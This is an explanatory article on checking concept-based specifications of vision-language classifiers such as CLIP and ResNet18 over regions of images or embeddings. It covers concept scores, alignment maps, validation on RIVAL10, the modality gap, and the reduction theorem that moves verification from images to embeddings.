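# Checking specifications of vision-language models over regions of images or embeddings

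## What it means to check a model over a region

Neural network verification seeks mathematical guarantees about what a trained network does. A specification is a statement about the network's inputs and outputs that is true or false at each input. Verification tries to show that the statement is true at every input in a chosen set, called the scope. The scope may be a folder of photographs, or it may be a region, which is an infinite set of points described by a few constraints, such as all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Since no one can test infinitely many points one by one, a guarantee over a region has to come from reasoning about all its points together.

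Verifying an image classifier first requires a property to check. Bollig (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Verification work on images has therefore concentrated on properties that need no such definition, above all robustness, which means that small changes to an image should not change its label.

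Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, make it possible to state properties in everyday words. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) used one such model, CLIP, to express properties this way and then tried to prove them. The running example here is one of theirs. If a classifier labels an image "truck", the image should score higher for wheels than for ears. Checking this requires knowing how the score for wheels is computed and which images the claim covers.

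### How CLIP compares an image with a text

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for images and text. In the version Mangal and colleagues used, the image network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values, and returns 512 numbers.

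Because an image and a sentence end up as vectors in the same space, one can measure how closely they point in the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling a doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1 before it compares them, so their cosine equals their dot product.

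Training shapes the directions of CLIP's embeddings. Radford and colleagues trained the two networks on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, adjusting the networks to raise the cosine of each true pair and lower the cosine of the more than one billion wrong pairings in each batch. Nobody had to label wheels or ears in the pictures, so whatever CLIP learned about them came from the captions.

The result can also classify images. For each class, one writes a caption, such as "A photo of a truck.", and computes its embedding. A new image gets the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine with the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.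 On RIVAL10, the ten-class subset of ImageNet in Mangal and colleagues, the closest caption was right for 98.79% of the test images. Radford and colleagues found that the method performed poorly on satellite images, traffic signs and counting objects.

The caption doesn't have to name a class. It can mention wheels instead, and the cosine between the image and caption embeddings is then the concept score for wheels. For a given image, wheels > ears means that the score for wheels exceeds the score for ears. A single score is hard to interpret, partly because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate cones of the space, as Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. The running property at least compares two scores of the same image.

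CLIP is old by the standards of the field, but *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as one of the most widely adopted vision-language models.

### Encoder and head

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns the image into an embedding, and the head turns the embedding into a label. In symbols, with x for the image,

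f(x) = f_head(f_enc(x))

Nearly all the computation happens in the encoder. If z is the image embedding and t_c is the caption embedding for class c, both scaled to length 1, CLIP's head gives class c the score t_c · z, and CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. With ten classes and 512-number embeddings, the head has 5,120 weights.

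Classifiers without a text component can be split in the same way. Mangal and colleagues also examined a ResNet18, a common image network whose head is a single linear layer that maps 512 numbers to ten class scores. The split is useful for verification because the head sees the image only through its embedding. In CLIP, for example, both the label and the concept scores are computed from the embedding, so two images with the same embedding either both satisfy the running property or both violate it.

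### The property at one image, and over a scope

At a single image the running property is an implication:

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

The property is false only when the model outputs truck and the score for wheels is lower than or equal to the score for ears. Suppose an image labelled truck scores 0.25 for wheels and 0.19 for ears (invented numbers). The property is true for that image, and swapping the two scores makes it false. If the model labels the image dog, the property is true whatever the scores are, because the condition is not met. A model that never outputs truck therefore satisfies the property everywhere. This is logically correct, but it makes the property a flawed test of quality. The condition depends on the model's label rather than on what the picture shows, so it applies to a bus labelled truck but not to a truck labelled car.

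Mangal and colleagues extend this from one image to many with a definition that the rest of the subject relies on. A model f satisfies a specification e over a scope B when e is true at every x in B:

∀x ∈ B: e is true of f at x

A model satisfies a property over a region only if the property holds at every point in it, so one failure among a million images is enough to violate it. The result also depends on the rule used to compute the concept scores, because a different rule could reverse a close comparison even if the classifier stayed the same.

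The same "for all" form covers many properties that do not involve concepts. Bollig gives the example of two networks that choose the same class for every x in a set R. If this is true, the smaller, faster network can replace the larger one for inputs in R.

Three kinds of scope are used in practice. The broadest is the set of all inputs, which suits a network meant to compute the maximum of its inputs, because every input has a right answer. For images, this scope is usually too broad. The number of different images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, has more than 360,000 digits, and almost all of these images look like static. The classifier must still label each one. It will label some of the static as truck, and there is no reason to expect those images to score higher for wheels than for the concept that wheels is compared with. Mangal and colleagues report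 that attempts to verify behaviour on such inputs typically fail without producing a useful counterexample.

Ideally, a check would cover the set of all realistic images. No one has found a mathematical description that includes every realistic image and excludes the rest, which Mangal and colleagues call an unsolved problem. A region serves as a substitute. It might be a ball containing every image within a fixed distance of one photograph, or a box of embeddings with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 numbers. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that CLIP embeddings of the same visual concept form compact, well-separated clusters, which is some reason to think that regions of embeddings can track meaning. But knowing that the embeddings of known images form a cluster doesn't tell us what else lies between them.

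The narrowest scope is a finite set of images, such as the roughly 5,000 test images of RIVAL10. These are all real photographs, and a computer can check the model on each one in turn.

### What carries over from one scope to another

Choosing a smaller scope changes the claim but not the model. The definition determines how claims over different scopes relate. Let A be a subset of B.

- If the property is true on all of B, it is true on all of A.
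- If A contains a counterexample, that same point refutes the property on B.
- If the property is true on all of A, the points of B outside A remain open.

A proof that the running property holds for every image within a certain distance of a truck photograph also covers every smaller distance. It does not cover images farther away, whether they are other photographs or larger changes to the same one. If the property is proved on region A and on region C, it holds on the two together, so a verifier can split a difficult region into pieces and check each separately.

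The rules also give a way to handle a set that is hard to describe, such as all photographs of trucks. One can prove the property over a region that contains the whole set, and it then holds for every photograph in the set. However, a counterexample in the region may be a point that no photograph produces, in which case the property fails over the region but may still hold for the photographs.

Shrinking a specification's scope makes it easier to prove but makes the proof less informative. The scope can shrink to a single image, where checking takes one calculation, or to nothing, where every specification is true. A report that a model "satisfies" a property therefore means little unless the reader knows the scope.

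### Four results of a check

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest among verification tools, and the contest's rules show how a check works. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The organisers write the specification as a description of a counterexample. For the running property, the counterexample would be an x in B that the model labels truck and scores no higher for wheels than for ears. A tool finds such an x, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

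A proof shows that no point of B violates the specification, including points no one has tested. An outsider can check a counterexample, a point that does violate it, by running the network on it once. When tools return conflicting results, the contest therefore requires the tool reporting a violation to supply the input, and the organisers recompute the output. A claimed proof has no such quick check, and the correct answer to a task is generally unknown in advance. Kaulen and colleagues give 10 points for a correct result of either kind and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

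An estimated rate is a weaker result than a proof, but it is often the only one available for a large model. Someone draws images at random from a stated source, counts how many satisfy the property, and concludes, for example, that at least 99% of images from that source satisfy it, with 95% confidence. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. NNV, one of the tools in the contest, includes a statistical method of this kind because it works better on large networks, though Kaulen and colleagues note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. There can be many counterexamples even when the estimated rate is high. A proof for a region also covers every subset of it, but an estimated rate may not apply to subsets of the source. A property can hold for 99% of all photographs and fail for every one taken at night, if night photographs make up less than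 1% of the source. If even one of the sampled images fails, the property does not hold throughout any scope containing that image.

The remaining possibility is that the verifier gives no answer, because the time limit expires or the method is too coarse. Many verifiers compute an outer boundary around all the outputs that a region can produce. If everything inside the boundary is acceptable, the property is proven. If some of it is not, the property remains undecided, because the boundary may be loose and the network may never produce the unacceptable outputs. A search that finds no counterexamples also counts as no answer unless it covered the whole scope. NNV, for example, first tries a fixed number of sample inputs, and if none of them violates the property, it goes on to a more thorough analysis. The contest awards zero points for no answer, and such a result provides almost no evidence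 for or against the property.

### Testing every member of a finite set

When the scope is finite, ordinary testing can prove that a model satisfies a property. If a program runs the classifier on all 5,000 images of a test set and the property in the running example holds for every one, the classifier satisfies the property over that set, with no sampling error and no need for a solver. If the property holds for only 4,950 of the images, the satisfaction rate on that set is exactly 99%, with no confidence level needed, and the classifier does not satisfy the property over the set.

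If someone uses the same 5,000 results to judge other images, the results are only a sample, and conclusions drawn from them are uncertain. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the new images come from the same source. For example, a perfect score on web photographs of trucks is poor evidence about trucks in satellite images.

Testing a model on one image does not prove that a property holds for a near copy, because the copy is a different input. When Radford and colleagues compared CLIP embeddings to find duplicates in their data, they repeatedly found pictures with fine textures, such as fur or stripes, whose embeddings had surprisingly low similarity to those of the same picture resized by a different method. A viewer would take the two versions for the same image.

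## Stating a property in concepts and testing the concept scores

Constraints on pixels can express robustness, but nobody knows how to express "has wheels" this way. A wheel may appear anywhere in the frame, at any size and from any angle, and the same grey values can form a tyre in one photograph and road in another. Mangal and colleagues therefore write specifications in a language, Con_spec, that refers to concepts by name instead of to pixels. A separate function scores how strongly an image shows each concept.

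### The language Con_spec

A user of Con_spec first lists the concepts and the classes that matter for the task. The language then offers two basic statements about an image:

- con₁ > con₂ is true when con₁ scores higher on the image than con₂.
- predict(c) is true when c is the model's single highest-scoring class.

"Not", "and" and "or" combine these into longer statements, and A ⇒ B is short for "not A, or B". Con_spec has no "for all" because the scope supplies it.

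The language also does not specify how the scores are computed. Mangal and colleagues call the scoring function rep. It takes a concept's name and returns a function from images to numbers, which could even be a neural network trained for that one concept.

A further statement, hasCon(con), abbreviates a list of comparisons. It says that con scores higher than every other concept in the list:

hasCon(con) = (con > con₁) ∧ (con > con₂) ∧ …

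This is a relative notion of "having". Taken over the full list, and leaving ties aside, hasCon is true of exactly one concept on every image, even a photograph of a blank wall. It also can't be true of two concepts at once, which causes trouble in one of the examples that Mangal and colleagues give, for a classifier with the classes cat, dog, bird, car and truck:

hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

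If wheels and metallic are each compared with every other concept on the list, the condition requires both metallic > wheels and wheels > metallic. No image meets it, so every classifier would satisfy the specification. Mangal and colleagues typically compare a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the image, which avoids this problem. For a truck photograph, wheels and metallic must then each score higher than concepts such as tail and wings, which is possible.

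In that example, concepts imply a label, whereas in the running property, predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, the label implies a comparison between concepts. Mangal and colleagues concentrate on properties of this second form. They describe the comparison on the right as a formal explanation of the label, because it should hold for the image if the model outputs truck for the right reasons.

### From a word to a score

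Mangal and colleagues use CLIP to implement rep. The score for wheels takes four steps.

1. Insert the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo of a {}.", "a blurry photo of the {}.", "a sketch of a {}." and "a photo containing a {} object."
2. Run each caption through CLIP's text encoder, which gives one list of 512 numbers per caption.
3. Average these lists, entry by entry, to get a single vector for the concept.
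4. Compute the cosine between that vector and the image's embedding.

With g_txt and g_img for CLIP's two encoders and t₁, …, t_n for the captions, the formulas are

v_wheels = (g_txt(t₁) + … + g_txt(t_n)) / n

rep(wheels)(x) = cos(g_img(x), v_wheels)

Averaging makes the wording of any single caption matter less, since each wording gives a slightly different embedding. Suppose two captions have the two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which average to (0.8, 0.4). An image with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.80 with one caption and 0.96 with the other, but 0.98 with the average, because the image lies between the two captions. The templates are the same for nouns and adjectives, so the captions for metallic include the ungrammatical "a photo of a metallic." as well as "a photo of a metallic object."

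The recipe comes from *Text2Concept*, by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues. To find a concept's direction in embedding space, earlier methods needed someone to collect two sets of example images for every concept, one with the concept and one without. With text, adding a concept takes a few dozen runs of the text encoder.

### Reading another classifier through CLIP

ResNet18, the image classifier in the case study, has no text encoder. Its embeddings also have 512 entries, but entry 17 in ResNet18 has nothing to do with entry 17 in CLIP. To compare a ResNet18 embedding with the caption vector for wheels, one first has to carry it over into CLIP's space. Mangal and colleagues do this with an alignment map, r(z) = Mz + d, where M is a 512-by-512 matrix and d is a vector. They choose M and d by least squares:

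M, d = argmin (1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} ‖M f_enc(x) + d − g_img(x)‖²

For every image x in the training set D, the formula takes the ResNet18 embedding f_enc(x), maps it, and measures the squared distance to CLIP's embedding of the same image. The best M and d make the average of these distances as small as possible. The fit needs no labels, only the 21,000 training images of RIVAL10 and 50 passes of gradient descent to set about 263,000 numbers. The concept score for ResNet18 is then

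rep(wheels)(x) = cos(M f_enc(x) + d, v_wheels)

Judging ResNet18 by a score from CLIP's own image encoder instead would require a verifier to analyze two large encoders at once. The score would also describe CLIP's embedding of the picture rather than what ResNet18's embedding contains.

The evidence that such a simple map works is empirical. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that a single linear layer predicts one model's image embeddings from another's surprisingly well, even when the models differ in design and training. To test the maps, Moayeri and colleagues mapped embeddings from models trained without captions into CLIP's space and assigned each image to the nearest class caption. On a task with 17 broad categories, vision models trained without any labels reached 85% accuracy. They also tried mapping the text vector into the classifier's space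 and found this less effective. Later work has kept the method, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits its map with the same least-squares formula.

### The validation on RIVAL10

A score is useful for verification only if it roughly matches what people mean by the concept. Mangal and colleagues checked this on the 26,000 images of RIVAL10. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), which documents the dataset, every image has a yes-or-no label for each of 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings, hairy and metallic. For each attribute present, the image also has a mask marking the pixels that show it. For metallic, tall, long and a few others, the mask covers the whole object.

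Mangal and colleagues used the attribute labels to decide which comparisons to expect. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images of that class have it. Six attributes are relevant to truck: wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text (visible lettering). The other twelve count as irrelevant. Each relevant attribute should score higher than each irrelevant one on truck images, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons, such as wheels > wings and metallic > tail. The ten classes together give 522 comparisons.

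For each comparison, Mangal and colleagues measured the satisfaction rate on the test images of the class. With CLIP's own scores, the rates for truck were consistently high except in comparisons that involve text. They report similar results for car and the remaining classes, and similar trends when they computed the scores from ResNet18 through the alignment map. They take this as strong evidence that the scores are high quality.

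The results look less favorable in their selection of comparisons for the solver. They kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images, then checked 37 specifications for truck with CLIP's own scores. This suggests that 35 of the 72 comparisons did not meet the threshold. At most 12 of those 35 involve text, so at least 23 others would have failed on 5% or more of the images.

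The 70% rule may cause some of these failures. Mangal and colleagues reason that an ideal score would satisfy the sensible comparisons for a class on every image of that class. But the rule counts an attribute as relevant even when up to 30% of the images lack it. On a truck with no lettering, a perfect score would not necessarily rank text above wings, since the picture shows neither. This could explain part of the weakness of text. The captions may explain more of it, because "a photo of a text." describes a printed page better than a company name on the side of a truck.

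### How well the map fits

On the test images, the alignment map has a coefficient of determination (R²) of 0.786 and a mean squared error of 0.963. R² compares the map's errors with the spread of the CLIP embeddings. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a map that does no better than always predicting the average embedding, so this map accounts for roughly 79% of the variation. The mean squared error is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Mangal and colleagues call the error low and the R² high. Whether the remaining 21% matters depends on where it lies, because a small difference between two scores can decide a strength comparison.

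They call an alignment faithful if r(f_enc(x)) equals g_img(x) for every image x, and they show two photographs for which this equality clearly fails. The first shows a plane, which CLIP labels correctly. ResNet18 labels it ship, and so does CLIP's classification head when given the mapped ResNet18 embedding. The second shows a ship, which CLIP also labels correctly, but both ResNet18 and CLIP's head, given the mapped embedding, label it frog.

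These photographs are evidence against a perfect fit, but that may not be a problem. If the aim is to find out what ResNet18's embedding contains, the mapped embedding should preserve ResNet18's mistakes. A map that corrected the misread plane would hide the error that the check is supposed to expose. Mangal and colleagues conclude that, since any score needs statistical validation anyway, one can validate the mapped score directly and use it without assuming that it equals CLIP's.

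Canizales and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2024 work, later tested such maps more closely. They trained small linear detectors for single concepts on labelled images, using the classifier's own embeddings. They then mapped embeddings into CLIP's space, mapped them back with a second learned map, and compared the detectors' scores before and after this round trip. On one hand-picked set of images, the score from ResNet18's horns detector fell from 0.77 to 0.65. For VGG19, an older network whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, the horns score fell from 0.99 to 0.44, while the wings score rose from almost zero to 0.33.

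Canizales and colleagues also removed a concept in CLIP's space before mapping back. In one example, removing wheels lowered the wheels detector's output from 0.92 to 0.79, and removing ears lowered it to 0.84. They count any fall as a pass. The small difference between the two cases suggests that CLIP's direction for wheels captures only part of what a detector trained on labelled images picks up, or that mapping back restores much of what was removed.

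### Whether a high score means the concept is visible

The RIVAL10 validation works class by class, showing that truck images tend to score higher for wheels than for wings. A score based only on how strongly each concept is associated with the image's class would also pass this test. Checking whether the score detects the concept itself requires comparing images of the same class with and without that concept.

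Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. Concept bottleneck models compute concept scores first and predict the label from those scores alone, so they depend heavily on accurate scores. For each test, the researchers picked a concept, a class strongly linked to it and another class that never has it. They drew three random groups of images: the linked class with the concept, the linked class without it, and the other class. They averaged the CLIP scores in each group and repeated the draw ten times. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept scored higher than the group with it.

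| Dataset | Linked class, concept present | Linked class, concept absent | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB (bird species) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The numbers appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. On CUB, bird photographs that show a part score the same on average as those that don't, and the failure rate is 50%, the same as chance. The difference between classes is much larger, at almost three points. CLIP's score for a part therefore depends mostly on whether the picture shows the kind of thing that usually has the part.

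The failure rates compare group averages, so they don't give the chance of an error on a single pair of images. Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared single pairs using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. The plain CLIP score got 0.55 on MonumAI, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.49 on CUB. Their correction, which is meant to keep only the part of the score that comes from the object's pixels, raised these to 0.59, 0.60 and 0.53.

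Because of a weakness in the experiment, the table may somewhat understate how well CLIP separates photographs that show a part from those that don't. Photographs in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the scores of those photographs.

Moayeri and colleagues had obtained a far better result on RIVAL10, an average AUROC of 0.8 for predicting attributes from mapped embeddings. The two findings are compatible because they pooled all ten classes, and most of the pooled images with wheels show vehicles, while most without wheels show animals. A score that separates vehicles from animals therefore does well on wheels, even if it doesn't distinguish trucks whose wheels are in the frame from trucks whose wheels are not.

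This weakens the running property more than it weakens most uses of CLIP. If the score for wheels is largely a score for "vehicle", then predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears means little more than that images the model labels truck have embeddings that resemble vehicles. The property would still catch a dog labelled truck if the embedding remained dog-like, but it could not show that the model used the wheels. A stricter test could use RIVAL10, whose labels separate trucks with visible wheels from trucks without, and whose masks make it possible to black out the wheels and score the image again.

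### The gap between image and text embeddings

Another known defect in the scores comes from CLIP's image and text embeddings lying in different cones. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures this separation, called the modality gap, as the distance between the average image embedding, μ_img, and the average text embedding, μ_txt.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) offers a simple model of what the gap does to a score. It treats an image embedding as μ_img + a, where a carries the content of the picture, and a concept's text embedding as μ_txt + b, where b carries the concept. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, their dot product is

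(μ_img + a) · (μ_txt + b) = μ_img · μ_txt + a · μ_txt + μ_img · b + a · b

Only the last term compares the picture's content with the concept. When the scores for wheels and ears are compared on a single image, the terms without b are the same for both concepts and cancel, but μ_img · b does not. That term is the same for every image but can differ between concepts, so it may favor one concept on all images. It can decide the outcome of a strength comparison, but it doesn't affect the rankings in *Hide and Seek*, which ranks many images by one concept.

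Mean-centring is the usual remedy. Canizales and colleagues subtract the dataset's average image embedding from every image embedding, subtract an average text embedding from every concept vector, and rescale the results to length 1. They compute the text average from about 13,000 words common in image captions. The original 2024 scores lacked this correction.

In an invented example of the effect of the image part, the average image scores 0.22 for wheels and 0.15 for ears, and one photograph scores 0.24 and 0.19. The photograph satisfies wheels > ears without centring but not with it, because its scores are above average by 0.02 for wheels and 0.04 for ears. Centring compares how far each concept's score is above its average, rather than the scores themselves.

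That is arguably the better question, but the evidence that centring generally improves results is mixed. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) measured its effect on CLIP's classification accuracy with captions adapted to each dataset. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on a collection of flowers and rose by 4.1 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The paper calls centring "a diagnostic, not a practical improvement". *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that subtracting the averages brings the two centres together but leaves the two distributions almost as far apart as before. Centring also makes the score depend on the images used to compute the average, so adding satellite pictures to the dataset could change whether a truck photograph satisfies wheels > ears. It does little to fix the problem that Kazmierczak and colleagues found,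 because subtracting the image average lowers the wheels score of every truck by the same amount, whether or not its wheels are visible.

### Testing whether the label depends on a concept

Even a perfect concept score would leave a question that strength comparisons can't answer. A model may output truck on images that score high for wheels without making any use of wheels. Canizales and colleagues address this by erasing concepts from the embedding and watching the label. In the simplest case, with one concept vector c of length 1, the erased version of an embedding z is

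z′ = z − (c · z) c

which makes the score for c exactly zero and changes z as little as possible. They extend the formula to erase several concepts while preserving the scores of others. For a classifier such as ResNet18, they erase in CLIP's space, map the result back and run the head on it.

They look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the label unchanged when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the label. A set is minimal if no concept can be dropped from it without losing this effect on the label.

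With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to erase, too many to try, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. They tested this by adding up to ten random concepts back to abductive explanations. The label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the group of images. An abductive explanation from their method is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that its concepts suffice for the label. For contrastive explanations, they prove that relying on the assumption gives the right answer even when it is false.

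The explanations were short. Canizales and colleagues analysed four groups of images in detail, and in each group, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Many explanations mixed sensible concepts with strange ones. For example, one of the most common explanations for CLIP's correct label on ship images was the set boat, sausage, wreck and sea. A classifier that relies on irrelevant concepts could produce such a result, but so could a poor concept vector for sausage. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues suspect that its badly fitting map may be the cause.

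### A proof relative to the score

The same ambiguity affects Con_spec. When a solver finds a point labelled truck where ears scores higher than wheels, the fault may lie with the classifier, the alignment map or CLIP's representation of wheels. When it finds a proof, an error in one of the scores may be the reason the property holds. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the verification is "sound only with respect to" the interpretation that rep gives to the concepts. For ResNet18, a proof of the running property would show that wherever the model outputs truck within the scope, its mapped embedding points more towards the captions about wheels than those about ears. The proof would apply to photographs of wheels only to the extent that the wheels score tracks them.

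They respond by limiting verification to concepts that CLIP represents well, as judged by the statistical validation. This screens out a concept like text, whose comparisons fail visibly, but not a score that tracks the class instead of the part, because such a score passes a test by class. They also expect rep to improve as vision-language models grow. Size alone may not improve it, since *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* reports that zero-shot performance does not rise steadily as the text encoder gets larger.

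## Moving the check from images to embeddings

To check the running property on ResNet18 directly, a solver would have to handle 150,000 colour values passing through a network with about 11 million learned numbers. Mangal and colleagues instead check the property on embeddings, where the solver has 512 unknowns and needs only the head (5,130 learned numbers), the alignment map and the caption vectors. They prove that the two checks give the same answer if the solver covers exactly the embeddings that the images in the scope produce. That set is usually unknown, so in practice the solver checks a different one.

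### The reduction theorem

For a scope B of images, f_enc(B) is the set of their embeddings:

f_enc(B) = { f_enc(x) : x ∈ B }

The theorem holds for every specification e in Con_spec:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e ⇔ (f_head, rep_emb, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The left side is about the full model on images, and the right side is about the head alone on embeddings. The function rep_emb is the concept score with the encoder taken out. For ResNet18 it takes an embedding z and returns

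rep_emb(wheels)(z) = cos(Mz + d, v_wheels)

The proof starts with a single image x and its embedding z = f_enc(x). Con_spec has only two basic statements, and each has the same truth value at x as at z:

- predict(truck): since f(x) = f_head(z), the full model outputs truck on x exactly when the head outputs truck on z.
- wheels > ears: since rep(wheels)(x) = rep_emb(wheels)(z), and likewise for ears, the comparison has the same result.

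The truth value of a specification built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts. By induction on how specifications are built up, longer ones also have the same truth value at x and z.

The result for one image extends to the whole scope B, so e is true at every image in B exactly when it is true at every embedding in f_enc(B). Suppose e is true at every image in B. Each z in f_enc(B) is the embedding of some image in B, so e is true at z. Conversely, suppose e is true at every z in f_enc(B). Each image in B has its embedding in that set, so e is true at the image. If a thousand images share one embedding, checking e at that embedding checks it for all of them.

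The proof does not depend on how well the alignment map M fits. The theorem would hold even if M were filled with random numbers, although the scores would then be meaningless. The theorem therefore moves the check from images to embeddings but does not make the wheels score more trustworthy.

### Why the score has to use the classifier's own encoder

The second basic statement has the same truth value at x and z only because ResNet18's score is computed from its own embedding. If the score were instead computed from CLIP's image encoder, as cos(g_img(x), v_wheels), two photographs could have the same ResNet18 embedding and the label truck but different CLIP embeddings. If wheels scores higher than ears on one photograph and lower on the other, the running property is true for the first and false for the second, but a check at their shared ResNet18 embedding can return only one answer for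 both.

A verifier could fix this by checking pairs of embeddings, one from each encoder. But it would have to determine which pairs the images in B produce, and this requires analysing both encoders together. The problem arises because the alignment is not faithful, as shown by the plane that ResNet18 mistakes for a ship. If it were faithful, the two ways of computing the score would agree.

CLIP needs no alignment map, because its label and its concept scores already come from the same image embedding. Mangal and colleagues state the matching theorem for it:

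(g_head ∘ g_img, rep, B) ⊨ e ⇔ (g_head, rep_emb, g_img(B)) ⊨ e

Here g_head ∘ g_img means applying the image encoder and then the zero-shot head, and rep_emb(wheels)(z) is cos(z, v_wheels). The proof is the same. The check also no longer includes the text encoder. Because the captions are fixed, one can compute their embeddings once and give them to the solver as constants.

The theorem holds wherever one cuts the network into encoder and head. At one extreme the encoder does nothing, so f_enc(B) is B itself and the head is the entire network. The set to check is then no harder to describe than B, but the solver has to analyse every layer. A later cut leaves the solver fewer layers to analyse but makes the set of embeddings harder to describe. Mangal and colleagues cut ResNet18 just before its last layer.

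### When a simpler region replaces the exact set

If the scope B is finite, we can compute f_enc(B) by running the encoder on each image. Nobody can do this for all photographs of trucks, or for all images in a ball around one photograph. Even when B has a simple shape, the encoder can distort it into one that no short list of constraints describes. The verifier therefore checks a simpler region R, such as a box. How R overlaps with f_enc(B) determines what the result implies for B.

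| Region R compared with f_enc(B) | A proof over R | A counterexample in R |
|---|---|---|
| R equals f_enc(B) | The property holds on B | The property fails on B |
| R contains f_enc(B) and other points | The property holds on B | The property fails on B only if an image in B has this embedding |
| R is a part of f_enc(B) | The property holds for the images in B whose embeddings lie in R; the rest remain open | The property fails on B |
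| R misses some of f_enc(B) and contains other points | The property holds for the images in B whose embeddings lie in R; the rest remain open | The property fails on B only if an image in B has this embedding |

The extra points in a box can produce false counterexamples. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the embeddings of the images in B all lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box around them is the whole unit square, which includes the corner (1, 0). If the property fails only near that corner, the solver will report a counterexample even though every image in B satisfies the property. A box limits each coordinate separately, so it cannot represent relationships between coordinates, such as two that rise and fall together. With 512 coordinates, there are far more such relationships.

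A counterexample in R is a list of 512 numbers that may or may not be the embedding of an image. If it is the embedding of an image in B, the property fails on B. If it comes only from images outside B, such as static, the model violates the property on those images but may still satisfy it on B. If no image produces it, it shows nothing about the full model. The solver doesn't distinguish these cases. To refute the property on B, someone has to produce an image in B with that embedding, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. When Mangal and colleagues checked CLIP, their solver found a counterexample in every region they tried, and they could not tell whether the cause was CLIP or regions that were too permissive.

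The erasure tests of Canizales and colleagues have a similar limitation. The tests remove the concept of wheels from an embedding and run the head on the edited vector, which may not be the embedding of any image. A changed label shows how the head responds to that vector, but not necessarily how the full classifier would respond to a photograph of a truck without wheels.

A proof over a region R is less useful if R leaves out the embeddings of relevant images. Suppose R is a box around the embeddings of 2,000 known truck photographs. The proof covers those photographs, but one could have tested them directly, so it becomes useful when a new photograph's embedding also falls inside the box. If even one of that embedding's 512 coordinates is outside the box's limits, the proof does not cover the photograph.

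The table's last row is the usual case when B is meant to be all realistic images of a class. No one can describe that set mathematically, so no one can show that a box contains the embeddings of all those images, and the box will almost certainly contain other points too.

### The unexamined encoder

A proof over R does always establish something about images. It covers every image that the encoder maps into R, a set called the preimage of R:

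f_enc⁻¹(R) = { x : f_enc(x) ∈ R }

Running the encoder once on an image shows whether the image belongs to this set, and a monitor can do this while the classifier is in use. The proof does not describe the set as a whole, which might contain trucks, buses and patterns of static.

In the extreme case, suppose a new encoder returns the same point of R for every picture. The classifier would then give every picture the same label, but every proof over R would remain valid because it involves only the head, the map and the caption vectors.

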